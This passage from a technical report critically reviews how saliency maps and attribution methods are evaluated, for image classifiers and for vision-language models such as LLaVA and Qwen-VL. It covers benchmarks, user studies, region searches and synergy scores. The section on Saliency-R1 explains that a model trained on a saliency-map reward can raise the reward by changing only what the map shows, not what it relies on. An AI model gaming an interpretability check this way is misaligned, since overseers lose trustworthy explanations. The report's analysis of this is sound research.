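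Their published ranks suggest that the type of image matters at least as much. These are the rank correlations between the ImageNet ranking and the average ranking over the five medical groups:

| Model | ImageNet ranking against medical ranking |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.42 |
| Vision transformer | 0.14 |
| CLIP | −0.04 |

On ImageNet alone, the rankings for two different models correlate at 0.35 to 0.65. So one model's ranking on photographs predicts another model's ranking on photographs better than it predicts rankings on medical images. This is partly because the medical tests also used different networks, with separately trained weights and, for the transformer, a different design, MedViT-Base.

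Small differences in rank mean little in this benchmark. The ImageNet transformers have no ReLUs, so Guided Backpropagation produces the same maps as the gradient, as it did on EfficientDet-D0. On CLIP, the supplement lists the same insertion area (0.173) and deletion area (0.093) for both methods, but the main table gives them average ranks of 5.83 and 7.50. Two methods that produce the same maps can therefore differ by 1.7 in average rank, and many of the benchmark's winners lead by less.

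The supplement gives other reasons for caution. In its ImageNet results, the two metrics that restore a blurred image have identical scores in every row, so the average counts one result twice. Its ImageNet ranks also differ from those in the main table, such as 4.50 instead of 2.67 for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50. With the supplement's ranks, the correlations between ImageNet and medical images are 0.16 or lower.

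Kowsar and colleagues report a max-sensitivity of exactly zero for occlusion on ResNet-50 with ImageNet, which seems more likely to be a calculation error than a real result. They attribute the score to occlusion being deterministic, but the plain gradient is also deterministic and scores 0.477. Max-sensitivity is measured by adding noise to the image, so a score of zero would mean that the noise never changed the saliency map.

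Their finding that the methods differ much more in stability than in faithfulness also needs care. On ResNet-50, infidelity ranged only from 0.075 to 0.090, but the methods may have looked alike because the researchers had rescaled all the maps to run from 0 to 1. This rescaling destroys the signs needed to predict whether the output will rise or fall.

### Do the scores predict what helps people?

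If a metric could predict which saliency maps people find useful, it could replace some expensive user studies. Kares, Speith and colleagues tested this in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (2025) with about 170 graduates in information and communication technology. Each participant saw maps from only one of three methods. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, they looked at three photographs with their maps and estimated what percentage of photographs in the class a ResNet-50 would classify correctly. They then judged which of six further photographs it would get right.

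| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong judgements about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Average change under noise (lower is better) | 0.91 | 1.67 | 0.90 |
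| Share of the map inside a hand-drawn box (higher is better) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Guided Backpropagation did best on four of the seven metrics in the study, but Grad-CAM helped people most. Its advantage over both other methods in the accuracy estimates was statistically significant but small. Trust and satisfaction didn't differ between the groups.

The display may explain some of Grad-CAM's advantage. Its maps were laid over a clearly visible photograph and LIME's over a faint one, while Guided Backpropagation's had no photograph underneath, although all participants also saw the originals. The study had no group without maps, so we can't tell from it whether any of the three methods helped. ResNet-50 classifies roughly three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly, so if the test photographs were typical, a participant who answered "correct" every time would have made fewer mistakes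 than any of the groups.

Kares and colleagues then checked, within each group, whether classes with better metric scores had more accurate estimates. Of 21 combinations of metric and method, 12 showed a significant association, but by their count, better scores went with less accurate estimates in seven of these. For Grad-CAM and LIME, for example, estimates were more accurate for classes whose maps changed more under noise.

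Two of those seven probably come from misreading the sparseness metric. Kares and colleagues treat a low value as a sign of a concise map. Stassin and colleagues, who used the same software, describe the metric as a Gini index, which is high when a few pixels hold most of the importance. The scores fit that description, since the thin lines of Guided Backpropagation got 0.81 and the broad blobs of Grad-CAM got 0.43. If a high value is taken to mean a concise map, seven associations go the expected way and five don't.

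Deletion did best among the faithfulness metrics. For Guided Backpropagation, a deletion area that was worse by 0.05 was associated with estimates about 2.2 percentage points further off. The association was also significant for LIME, but not for Grad-CAM. The share of the map inside a hand-drawn box predicted the estimates for Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation. However, Julien Colin and colleagues had found in 2022 that neither this share nor the faithfulness metrics predicted how useful maps were to people.

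Even the statistically significant results are uncertain, because each metric had only 12 values per method, one for each class. The statistical model accounted for differences between participants but not for the possibility that some classes are easier to judge. In this experiment, metric scores sometimes predicted human performance, but not reliably enough to replace the participants.

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, collected people's opinions instead of testing their performance. For their PASTA dataset, 24 people gave about 633,000 ratings of explanations from 20 methods. The questions included whether the explanation matched how the rater would explain the class, whether it deserved trust and whether it was easy to understand. People generally preferred saliency maps to explanations based on named concepts, and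 preferred maps of ResNet-50 to maps of transformers.

The researchers then trained a network to predict the ratings. On images and attribution methods not used in training, its predictions for the first question had a rank correlation of about 0.50 with the most common human answer. Individual raters reached 0.84, but that figure is inflated because each rater's own answer counted towards the most common one. The network's predictions for how easy the maps were to understand reached only 0.25.

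Like the students' ratings in Bhusal and colleagues' study, these ratings measure plausibility. Choosing the explanation with the highest predicted rating for each image hardly changed faithfulness. The correlation between a pixel's score and its effect on the output was 0.063 for the chosen maps and 0.058 for the average method. At least by this metric, how much people liked an explanation was nearly unrelated to how well it reflected what the model uses.

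Kazmierczak and colleagues also modified RISE to favour random masks with a high predicted human rating over masks that raised the class probability. In one example, the predicted rating rose from 4.13 to 4.32 while the faithfulness score fell from 0.098 to 0.033. The new map left out some of the regions highlighted in the original and added others.

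## Saliency maps for models that read images and answer in words

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input. Some of these models score how well a caption matches the image, and others write an answer. Neither kind has a fixed list of classes whose logits a saliency map could explain.

CLIP belongs to the first group. It turns the image and the caption into two lists of numbers, and the match score is the cosine similarity between them. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion work as they do for a logit, because the score is a single number. The caption takes the place of the class, so "a dog" and "a bicycle" should give different maps of the same photograph. But deletion and insertion need a new quantity to measure. The evaluation of *Grad-ECLIP* (2025), a gradient method for CLIP, alters the marked pixels and checks how well CLIP still matches photographs with their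 captions in a retrieval test.

Models that write answers, such as LLaVA, Qwen-VL and InternVL, are harder to explain. A vision encoder turns patches of the image into tokens, which are lists of numbers, and passes them to a language model along with the prompt. The language model then writes one token at a time, each of which is a word or part of a word. The probability of the next one is

$$P(T_t \mid T_{<t}, I)$$

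where $I$ is the image and $T_{<t}$ is all the text so far, including the prompt. A map therefore explains one word at one point in one answer. In "a cat on a sofa", the maps for "cat" and "sofa" should differ, and by the time the model reaches "sofa", the words "a cat on a" have already made some continuations more likely than others.

### A map for one word

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, start from a method called the logit lens. A language model's last step multiplies its internal state by a matrix $W_U$, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the internal state $z_i$ at each image patch and reads off the score for the target word $k$:

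$$a_i = [W_U z_i]_k$$

This is quick, but it only shows which patches have internal states that resemble the word, not whether those patches affected the answer.

Liang and colleagues found two further problems. The maps break into fragments, because each patch's state already contains information from other patches. They also share patterns with the maps of earlier words. Their method, ERCR, corrects for both:

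1. Compute the map at 50%, 75% and 100% of the image's size, put the three maps on the same grid and average them.
2. Do the same for every earlier word, including the prompt, and combine those maps into a context map. Earlier words get more weight if the model's top predictions at that point had little in common with its top predictions for the target word.
3. Subtract the context map, multiplied by the factor that makes it fit the target's map best.
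4. Set negative values to zero and smooth the result.

Suppose the map for "sofa" gives the cat, the sofa and the wall 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, and the context map gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The best factor for scaling the context map is 0.47/0.66 = 0.71. Subtracting the scaled context map and setting negative values to zero leaves 0, 0.53 and 0.03, so the cat no longer appears in the map.

This is an improvement only if the cat didn't help the model recognise the sofa. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the context map may contain useful evidence. For words that name objects, the subtraction removed 83% of the map outside the object's outline, but also 58% of the map inside it.

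On captions by Qwen2-VL-2B, the overlap between maps and objects was 29.4%, compared with 27.4% for TAM, an earlier logit-lens method. The gain was larger on words that supposedly need no image, whose maps should stay nearly blank. That score rose from 68.4% to 91.6%. But a completely blank map would score perfectly, and if "on" counts as one of these words, a map loses points for showing why the model wrote "on" and not "under".

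### Deletion with the answer held fixed

If a model sees an altered photograph, it may write a different sentence, and then there is no longer a matching word to compare. Liang and colleagues avoid this by keeping the original text:

1. Let the model answer the prompt with the full image, and save the answer.
2. Choose a word, and keep the prompt and everything written before that word.
3. Replace the top 10% of the pixels in the word's map with a baseline image.
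4. Give the model the altered image with the saved text, and read off the log-probability of the same word. The model doesn't write anything new.
5. Repeat with 20% and 30% of the pixels.

Let $s_t(I)$ be the word's log-probability, $M_q$ a mask that is 1 on the top fraction $q$ of the pixels, and $B$ the baseline image. The drop under deletion and the gain under insertion are

$$\Delta^{\text{del}} = s_t(I) - s_t\big((1-M_q)\odot I + M_q\odot B\big)$$

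$$\Delta^{\text{ins}} = s_t\big(M_q\odot I + (1-M_q)\odot B\big) - s_t(B)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Higher is better for both. These are the results for words that name objects in captions. CAM is the older class activation map that Grad-CAM generalises.

| Model | Method | Drop, 10% deleted | Drop, 30% deleted | Gain, 10% restored | Gain, 30% restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
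| Qwen2-VL-2B | CAM | 0.871 | 1.964 | 1.786 | 2.736 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | TAM | 0.942 | 2.182 | 2.000 | 2.792 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | ERCR | 1.205 | 2.403 | 2.209 | 2.825 |
| InternVL3-2B | CAM | 0.188 | 0.683 | 2.373 | 4.792 |
| InternVL3-2B | TAM | 0.968 | 2.571 | 3.825 | 5.491 |
| InternVL3-2B | ERCR | 1.260 | 2.941 | 4.436 | 5.659 |

A drop of 1.205 divides the word's probability by about 3.3, and TAM's 0.942 divides it by 2.6. The comparison has no random map, but CAM's drop of 0.188 on InternVL3-2B shows that deleting 10% of the pixels can leave a word almost as likely as before. The larger drops therefore probably don't come from the missing pixels alone.

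Holding the text fixed can hide a word's dependence on the image. Suppose a model writes "he is wearing a badge, so he is an officer". If the evaluator erases the badge from the photograph, the word "badge" is still in the saved text, so "officer" may remain just as likely. A map that correctly traces "officer" back to the badge then gets no credit for it.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, built a method for such indirect routes. They estimate how much each token contributes directly to each later one, put these numbers in a matrix $\widehat W$, and add up the routes of every length:

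$$R = \gamma\widehat W + \gamma^2\widehat W^2 + \dots = (\mathbf I-\gamma\widehat W)^{-1}-\mathbf I$$

The factor $\gamma$ sets how much weight longer routes get. If a patch contributes 0.1 directly to "officer" and 0.5 to "badge", and "badge" contributes 0.6 to "officer", then with $\gamma = 1$ the patch gets a score of 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4 for "officer". In one photograph, the patch showing an officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 by direct contribution, 51st by the strongest route alone, and 2nd by all routes combined.

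Yuan and colleagues also hold the text fixed, but they score the whole response, so the score includes the effect of erasing a badge on the word "badge" itself. On Qwen3-VL-8B, leaving out the indirect routes lowered the average insertion area for image patches from 0.631 to 0.578 and raised the deletion area from 0.327 to 0.362.

### Searching for the regions directly

Instead of computing a map and then testing it by deletion, a method can build the map out of deletions. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, cut the image into 64 regions and look for a set $S$ that makes the word likely when only $S$ is visible and unlikely when $S$ is hidden:

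$$F(S) = P(\text{word} \mid \text{only } S) + 1 - P(\text{word} \mid \text{all but } S)$$

EAGLE starts with the best single region, then repeatedly adds the region that raises $F$ most until it has ranked all 64. That takes 2,080 comparisons, each with two runs of the model. For one word from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, EAGLE took about seven minutes, compared with five seconds for TAM.

On that model, EAGLE had an insertion area of 0.81 and a deletion area of 0.21. TAM had 0.58 and 0.32, and LLaVA-CAM, a gradient method, had 0.42 and 0.48. If hidden regions look the same in both tests, a random ranking has equal insertion and deletion areas on average, so LLaVA-CAM did no better than chance. EAGLE's lead is partly due to its search, which maximises nearly the same quantities that the test measures.

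### Does the marked evidence repair a wrong answer?

Vision-language models sometimes hallucinate, reporting objects that aren't in the image. Chen and colleagues used these errors to test saliency maps by their effect on the model's answer. They took the questions that a model got wrong in RePOPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. For each one, they computed a map for the correct answer and removed the regions that seemed to cause the error until the answer changed. On three models, the saliency method EAGLE corrected more than twice the share of errors that the best earlier method did when removing at most 10% of the regions.

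In one example, LLaVA-1.5 reported a snowboard, and the saliency map attributed the error to a surfboard. In another, InternVL3.5 missed a spoon partly hidden by a fork but found it once the head of the fork was removed.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reverse the intervention in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*. Their method, TRACE, keeps 10 of the 64 regions and hides the other 54. It tries 32 random sets of 10, ranks them by how probable they make the correct answer, and shifts its sampling towards regions that appear in the best sets. It repeats this for five rounds. They then check whether the model gives the correct answer when shown only the regions in the best set.

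| Method | Sets that may repair the answer | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | One of every size | 69.6% | 68.3% |
| IGOS++, which optimises a mask | One of every size | 72.6% | 70.3% |
| Greedy search, as in EAGLE | One of every size | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| TRACE | One set of 10 regions | 94.4% | 96.0% |

These percentages are less impressive than they look. LLaVA-CAM's insertion and deletion areas on the same questions were almost equal, 0.37 and 0.39 on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, so its ranking was about as good as a random one. Yet it repaired nearly 70% of the errors, because a yes-or-no answer can easily flip at one of the many steps. When the error is a false "yes", hiding most of the photograph may be enough to get a "no". Repairs from "no" to "yes", such as the one with the spoon, are better evidence. A test that kept 10 random regions would show how much of TRACE's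 success comes from the choice of regions.

TRACE also requires the correct answer in advance, so it can explain an error but can't detect one. The regions it finds aren't unique. When Gu and colleagues ran it on CLIP with sets of 8 and then 10 regions, the top 8 of the larger set shared only 46% of their regions with the smaller set. This exceeds the roughly 12.5% expected by chance, but several different sets can evidently support the same prediction. A repairing set is enough to produce the correct answer, though the model doesn't necessarily rely on those regions when given the whole photograph.

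### Which weights to randomise

The test that compares maps for two classes is easy to adapt to models that answer in words, because an evaluator can compare the maps for two words in one answer. Adapting the other older tests requires new decisions.

| Test | What the evaluator has to decide |
|---|---|
| Weight randomisation | Which part of the model to randomise, and which word to explain afterwards |
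| Stability under image noise | What counts as the same output when the wording can change |
| Stability under rewording (new) | Which prompts ask for the same thing |

The cascading test of Adebayo and colleagues randomises a classifier's single stack of layers one by one, starting from the output. In LLaVA, the same order would randomise the whole language model before reaching the vision encoder, so randomising each part separately is more informative. A model with random weights writes nonsense, so the evaluator also has to keep using the original word and text, as in the deletion test.

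*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) applies a CLIP attribution method to LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP's vision encoder unchanged. The maps are computed from only the encoder and the text query, and are structurally identical to those from CLIP by itself. We can therefore predict without an experiment that replacing all the language model's weights with random numbers would leave the maps unchanged. They may explain what the encoder matches with a phrase, but they can't explain why LLaVA wrote a particular word.

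An evaluator testing a region search such as EAGLE or TRACE should compare its rankings of regions, not the shapes in its maps. When *Playing the Network Backward* randomised all the weights of VGG-16 and a vision transformer, maps from LIME and KernelSHAP still had a HOG correlation of about 0.86 with the originals, although their rank correlation was low. The outlines of the regions come from the photograph, so randomising the weights doesn't change them. EAGLE and TRACE cut up the image in a similar way.

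Nobody seems to have published the full weight test on CLIP or on a model that writes answers, so we don't know how most of these methods would perform on it.

### Noise and rewording

For CLIP, stability under image noise works much as it does for a classifier, and the benchmark by Kowsar and colleagues included max-sensitivity scores for it. For a model that writes answers, slight noise may change "sofa" to "couch", so it makes sense to keep the original text and use only noisy images that hardly change the word's log-probability. Liang and colleagues say that maps should stay stable when someone resizes or pads the image, but their main scores measure overlap with objects and changes in log-probability, not how much the map changes. Published stability figures for such models are scarce.

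Unlike classifiers, these models take a prompt, so a test can change the prompt as well as the image. "Where is the cup in relation to the plate?" and "State the position of the cup relative to the plate" mean the same thing, so the map for the answer should stay about the same. A test could reword the prompt several times, keep the versions that leave the answer unchanged, and compare the maps for the same word in the answer. The test also needs questions about something else in the photograph, for which the map should change.

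Without those other questions, the test can be trivial to pass. In many models, the image comes before the prompt and each token can draw only on earlier tokens. The internal states of the image patches then can't depend on the prompt, so a plain logit-lens map for "left" is the same for every question. ERCR's maps can change with the question because the context map includes the words of the prompt.

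The closest experiment concerns the model's internal calculations, not its saliency maps. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaces the internal states of the text tokens and checks whether the answer then follows the information in the text states or in the image states. For questions about where one object is relative to another, these are the shares that followed the text states:

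| Wording | Synthetic images | Natural images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% | 92.9% |
| Different words | 97.0% | 87.1% |
| Different sentence structure | 86.5% | 93.7% |

The main route stayed the same for every wording, but for recognition tasks it changed when multiple-choice questions replaced open ones. If this holds more widely, a saliency map may correctly change with the format of the question, so the test should vary only the wording.

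*Improved Visual Grounding through Self-Consistent Explanations* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2023) trained for this kind of stability rather than testing for it. It used a language model to paraphrase phrases, then fine-tuned a vision-language model to highlight the same region for a phrase and its paraphrase. After fine-tuning, the maps located objects better on three standard datasets. But because the model was trained to make the maps for paraphrases agree, their agreement mostly shows that the training worked.

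### Maps as a training target

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, went further and made the saliency map part of the reward. They used about 8,000 questions, each with a hand-drawn box around the part of the image needed for the answer. The model, Qwen2.5-VL, writes out its reasoning before it answers. Their map adds up what each image patch contributes directly to the answer's logits by way of the words in the reasoning, and the reward is

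$$\frac{\text{saliency inside the box}}{\text{saliency in the whole image}}$$

The model also gets a reward for a correct answer and another for the right format. It writes eight responses to each question, and training reinforces those with above-average rewards.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Share of the map inside the box | Highest point inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.3% | 24.5% |
| Trained without the saliency reward | 25.3% | 32.6% |
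| Trained with the saliency reward | 30.1% | 38.6% |

More than half of the improvement came without the saliency reward. The reward did seem to help the model itself, since average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 1.5% higher with it. Even a model trained on the saliency reward alone, with no reward for correct answers, came within 0.6% of the full version.

Gong and colleagues treat a larger share of the map inside the box as a sign of more faithful reasoning. In this report's terms, that share measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because a person drew the box. It also stops being independent evidence once the model has trained on it, because the model can raise its reward either by relying more on the right region or by changing only the part of its calculation that the map shows.

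Suppose a model recognises cows partly by the grass around them. Its vision encoder mixes information between patches, so evidence from the grass can reach the answer through the patches that show the cow. Training could raise the share of the map inside the box from 40% to 90% without changing how much erasing the grass lowers the log-probability of "cow". The map would not show this continued reliance on the grass, because it counts only direct contributions.

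Gong and colleagues ran their main deletion and insertion tests on the 3B model before training, so the results don't show whether the map is still as faithful afterward. In those tests, the map had the best deletion scores of the methods compared on COCO captions, but with 15% of the pixels restored, its insertion score was 14.4, against 23.5 for TAM. Repeating the tests on the trained model would show whether training made the map less faithful. An evaluator could also erase everything outside the box and check whether this affects the answer less than it did before training, or train a second model with boxes in random places. If that model's maps moved into the random boxes while its answers still depended on the objects, the reward would have changed the maps without changing which parts of the image the model uses to answer.

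Yuan and colleagues use attribution scores during training to decide which words in a response get more of the credit for a correct answer. This puts less pressure on the map than rewarding it for matching a box drawn by a person. On Qwen3-VL-4B, the method raised the average over eight benchmarks from 63.99 to 65.27, although two of the eight scores fell slightly.

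## Explanations that join image and text

The saliency maps in the previous section cover only the image, while the question and the earlier words stay fixed. Even a correct map of this kind can miss part of the explanation, because an answer may depend on the combination of image and text. Suppose a photograph shows a red cup on the left and a blue cup on the right, and the question is "What colour is the cup on the left?" A vision-language model needs the question to identify the right cup and the photograph to determine its colour. A heatmap over the red cup and a highlight over the word "left" show that both mattered, but not that each mattered only because of the other.

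### Effects that appear only in combination

Give the model a score of 1 if it answers "red" and 0 if it doesn't. It scores 0 with the photograph alone, 0 with the question alone and 1 with both. If $v$ is the score with the listed inputs present, the joint effect is

$$v(\text{image, text})-v(\text{image})-v(\text{text})+v(\text{neither})=1-0-0+0=1$$

Adding the photograph or the question alone leaves the score at 0. But removing either one from the pair lowers the score from 1 to 0, so a deletion test credits each input with the whole point. An input's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score across every order in which the inputs could be added. The photograph adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is ½, as is the question's.

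These halves don't reveal that the inputs work together. Consider three models that predict pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a doctor's note:

| How the model works | Neither | X-ray only | Note only | Both | Shapley values | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It needs both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ and ½ | 1 |
| Either one is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ and ½ | −1 |
| Each adds half | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ and ½ | 0 |

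All three models have the same Shapley values, and only the joint effect distinguishes them. A positive joint effect is synergy and a negative one is redundancy.

Real inputs have many parts, and the joint effect of an image patch $i$ and a word $j$ can depend on which other parts are present. The Shapley interaction index averages it over every set $S$ of the other parts, where $n$ is the total number of parts:

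$$\Phi_{ij}=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\big[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\big]$$

If an answer needs one patch and two words, the patch and the first word have a joint effect of 1 when the second word is present and 0 when it is missing. The index weights these two cases equally, so its value is ½. With 30 parts, there are about a billion combinations to run through the model.

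### Three criteria and their gaps

In *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, Agarwal (2025) argues that explaining each input separately misleads people when a model takes more than one type of input. In the main example, a model receives an X-ray and a clinical note but predicts pneumonia from the note alone. A heatmap still marks the lungs and a text method marks "cough", so a clinician who sees both would assume the model had used the X-ray. Agarwal, who also led the earlier work on relative stability measures, proposes three criteria for explanations of such multimodal models.

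**Modality influence** compares the output and the explanation before and after a neutral substitute, such as a blank image, replaces a whole input $m$. If the output changes by $\Delta f_m$ and the explanation for that input changes by $\Delta E_m$, there must be constants $\alpha>0$ and $\beta\ge0$ such that

$$\Delta E_m\ge\alpha\,\Delta f_m-\beta$$

According to the accompanying text, the explanation should also hardly change when the output doesn't, but the formula sets only a lower limit on $\Delta E_m$. In the pneumonia example, blanking the X-ray leaves the output unchanged, so $\Delta f_m$ is 0 and any heatmap over the lungs satisfies the inequality, including the misleading explanation that motivated the criterion. An upper limit on $\Delta E_m$ would fix this.

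**Synergistic faithfulness** requires that keeping only the marked parts of one input leaves the output nearly the same, and that removing them changes it substantially. The other inputs stay complete, so despite the name, these are ordinary insertion and deletion tests on one input at a time. If the X-ray and the note are each enough for the diagnosis, removing the marked area of the lung doesn't change the output, so a correct map fails the deletion test.

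**Unified stability** covers changes within an input and across inputs. An explanation should change little when its own input changes without changing meaning. A small change $\eta$ to input $m$ should also have little effect on the explanation $E_n$ for another input:

$$\|E_n(x_m+\eta)-E_n(x_m)\|\le L\,\|\eta\|$$

This formula extends the Lipschitz measures for image maps, but a question can't change by a tiny amount as an image can. In a question about two cups, replacing "left" with "right" changes one word but should move the map to the other cup. The formula therefore needs a distance between sentences that reflects their meaning, which the paper doesn't define. The paper's only evidence for instability is one example, in which a photograph of a dog was changed slightly and the caption stayed the same, but the explanation ranked the concept "memes" above "puppy".

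### A score for synergy

Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, address the weakness of testing one input at a time. They take methods that rank both the image patches and the words of a question, then remove the top fraction $k$ of each, first separately and then together. Let $f$ be the probability of the model's answer, $I_k$ and $T_k$ the top-ranked parts of the image and the text, and $I_\emptyset$ and $T_\emptyset$ the absent image and text. The joint effects under deletion and insertion are

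$$D(k)=f(I\setminus I_k,\,T\setminus T_k)-f(I\setminus I_k,\,T)-f(I,\,T\setminus T_k)+f(I,T)$$

$$N(k)=f(I_k,T_k)-f(I_k,T_\emptyset)-f(I_\emptyset,T_k)+f(I_\emptyset,T_\emptyset)$$

The synergy score is the average of the areas under these two curves as $k$ goes from 0 to 1. For the question about the cups, a correct ranking puts the red cup and "left" at the top. Once both are removed, $D$ is 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. Once both are added back, $N$ is also 1. A ranking that puts them last scores about 0.

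The score works less well when the inputs are redundant. If the X-ray and the note are each enough on their own, a correct ranking gives 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1 under deletion and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 under insertion. A ranking that puts the decisive parts last gets about 0, which is higher than the correct ranking's score. The score rewards finding synergy only where the model has some, although Ky and colleagues present it as a remedy for redundancy. They chose datasets designed to limit how much the text alone reveals, which makes this problem less frequent in their benchmark.

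The tests covered eight methods and a random control on three datasets of questions about images: RePOPE, CVBench and MMStar. The models were LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and a 2B InternVL model, which is named InternVL-3.5 in the paper's main text and InternVL2 in its appendix. AttnLRP is a form of LRP for transformers, and Rollout multiplies attention weights across layers to trace where information came from.

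| Method | Average synergy score | Advantage over random ranking, adjusted for model and dataset |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.102 | 0.029 |
| Rollout | 0.101 | 0.028 |
| Rollout with gradients | 0.099 | 0.026 |
| Gradient times input | 0.090 | 0.017 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.089 | 0.016 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.084 | 0.011 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.081 | 0.008 |
| TAM | 0.081 | 0.008 |
| Random ranking | 0.073 | 0 |

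Ky and colleagues conclude that attention-based methods beat LLaVA-CAM and TAM, which were designed for vision-language models. They think these two methods mark whatever stands out in the picture. When the question was about a scarf, for instance, both marked a bright red mat. The differences between methods are statistically significant but small. The choice of model matters more, since on all three datasets random rankings on InternVL scored higher than any method did on the other two models. Integrated Gradients used only five steps along its path, which may have lowered its scores.

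Rollout's second place is a reason for caution. Plain Rollout uses only attention weights, so its map just before the model answers is the same for "yes" and "no". It would therefore fail the comparison of maps for two classes, as several older methods did.

### What the 0.92 correlation means

Ky and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.92 between their score and the exact Shapley interaction index on examples without planted synergy. They made the exact index computable by grouping the input into eight parts, which have only 256 combinations. The parts were the top-ranked patches, the top-ranked words, and six groups that each mix some of the remaining patches and words. They compared the score with the index on 200 examples for three methods and the random control, and found correlations from 0.90 to 0.94.

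Much of this agreement follows from the formulas. $N(k)$ is the joint effect of the top patches and top words when all six background groups are absent, and $D(k)$ is the same effect when all six are present. The exact index includes both terms and gives equal weight to each possible number of background groups present, from zero to six, so the two terms carry two sevenths of the weight. The correlation shows that the other terms usually rank the examples in a similar way, but not that a high score identifies a correct explanation.

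The synergy score, a shortcut, took an average of 11 seconds per question, compared with 281 seconds for the exact index on eight parts.

Ky and colleagues also argue that one-input tests are unreliable because the methods' rankings on image deletion and insertion were unrelated to their rankings on the same tests with words (Kendall's tau of −0.06). This argument is weak because a method can rank words well and patches badly, in which case both results are right. On Qwen2.5-VL, the insertion area minus the deletion area for images was also within 0.01 of zero for every method on every dataset, so a ranking based on these differences is mostly noise.

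### When is text absent?

Measuring any joint effect requires choosing what to give the model in place of the missing input. Ky and colleagues replace missing patches with heavily blurred ones and missing question words with padding, a filler token with no meaning. They leave the instructions around the question intact. But a large object may still be recognisable after blurring, and the model may not treat a string of padding as a question.

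The choice can change the result even if the model stays the same. Suppose a photograph contains a tennis racket and the model answers "Is there a tennis racket?" with "yes". These invented probabilities of "yes" compare two ways to remove the question:

| Text in place of the question | Clear photo, real question | Clear photo, substitute text | Blurred photo, real question | Blurred photo, substitute text | Joint effect |
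|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| "Is there an object in the picture?" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Most of the model's dependence on the photograph looks like synergy when the substitute is filler, but like an effect of the photograph alone when the substitute is the general question. Both figures are valid because they measure different things. Baselines for image maps raise the same problem, although a black or grey image is at least still an image. An evaluator should report the joint effect for more than one substitute.

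### Two models that answer for different reasons

An evaluator needs to know how the model works to tell which explanation is right. Agarwal called for artificial tasks in which the contribution of each input is known, and then helped build one. *GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026) generates grids of coloured shapes with questions such as "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?" The red squares to the left of the circle are the targets, and the circle is an anchor, an object that the question uses to specify a position.

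The dataset has two versions. In the pure version, some red squares are on the wrong side of the circle, so a model that counts every red square gets too high a number. In the spurious version, all the red squares are on the correct side, so counting every red square always gives the right answer.

Questions with several anchors need more care. If the squares must be left of a circle and above a star, the pure version includes one red square that is left of the circle but below the star, and another that is above the star but right of the circle. Each one catches a model that ignores one of the conditions. In general, if $V_i$ is the region allowed by anchor $i$, the generator puts at least one misleading object in

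$$C_k=\Big(\bigcap_{i\ne k}V_i\Big)\setminus V_k$$

for each anchor $k$ whenever that region has room.

Belsare and colleagues trained one copy of MDETR, a 2021 model that links phrases to boxes in an image, on each version. Each copy scored at or near 100% on the kind of scene it was trained on. On pure scenes, the copy trained on spurious ones scored only 49% overall and 8% on one group of counting questions with two anchors. It still scored 100% on the simplest questions, which ask only whether a scene contains a certain kind of object, such as a red circle, or how many it contains. This is good evidence that the two copies work differently, and it plays the same role as the planted evidence in tests of image classifiers.

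A useful explanation method should therefore give different results for the two models. The researchers tried three methods that produce maps and two that measure interaction as a single number. EMAP approximates the model as closely as possible using only the sum of an image score and a text score, and treats the remainder as interaction. InterSHAP uses the Shapley interaction index.

| Method | Result |
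|---|---|
| MultiViz | About 44% of the map was on the correct objects for both models |
| DIME | The maps were so diffuse that they covered the correct objects even for the shortcut model |
| MultiSHAP | 62% of the map was on the correct objects for the spatial model and 69% for the shortcut model |
| EMAP | It attributed about 60% of the shortcut model's predictive power to interaction |
| InterSHAP | Interaction fell from 0.92 to 0.63 as the number of anchors rose from one to three |

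Belsare and colleagues conclude that these methods can't be used to distinguish spatial reasoning from a shortcut. The result for MultiViz supports this most clearly. They also report that MultiSHAP located objects well but marked every red square, including those on the wrong side of the circle.

### Is there really only one right explanation?

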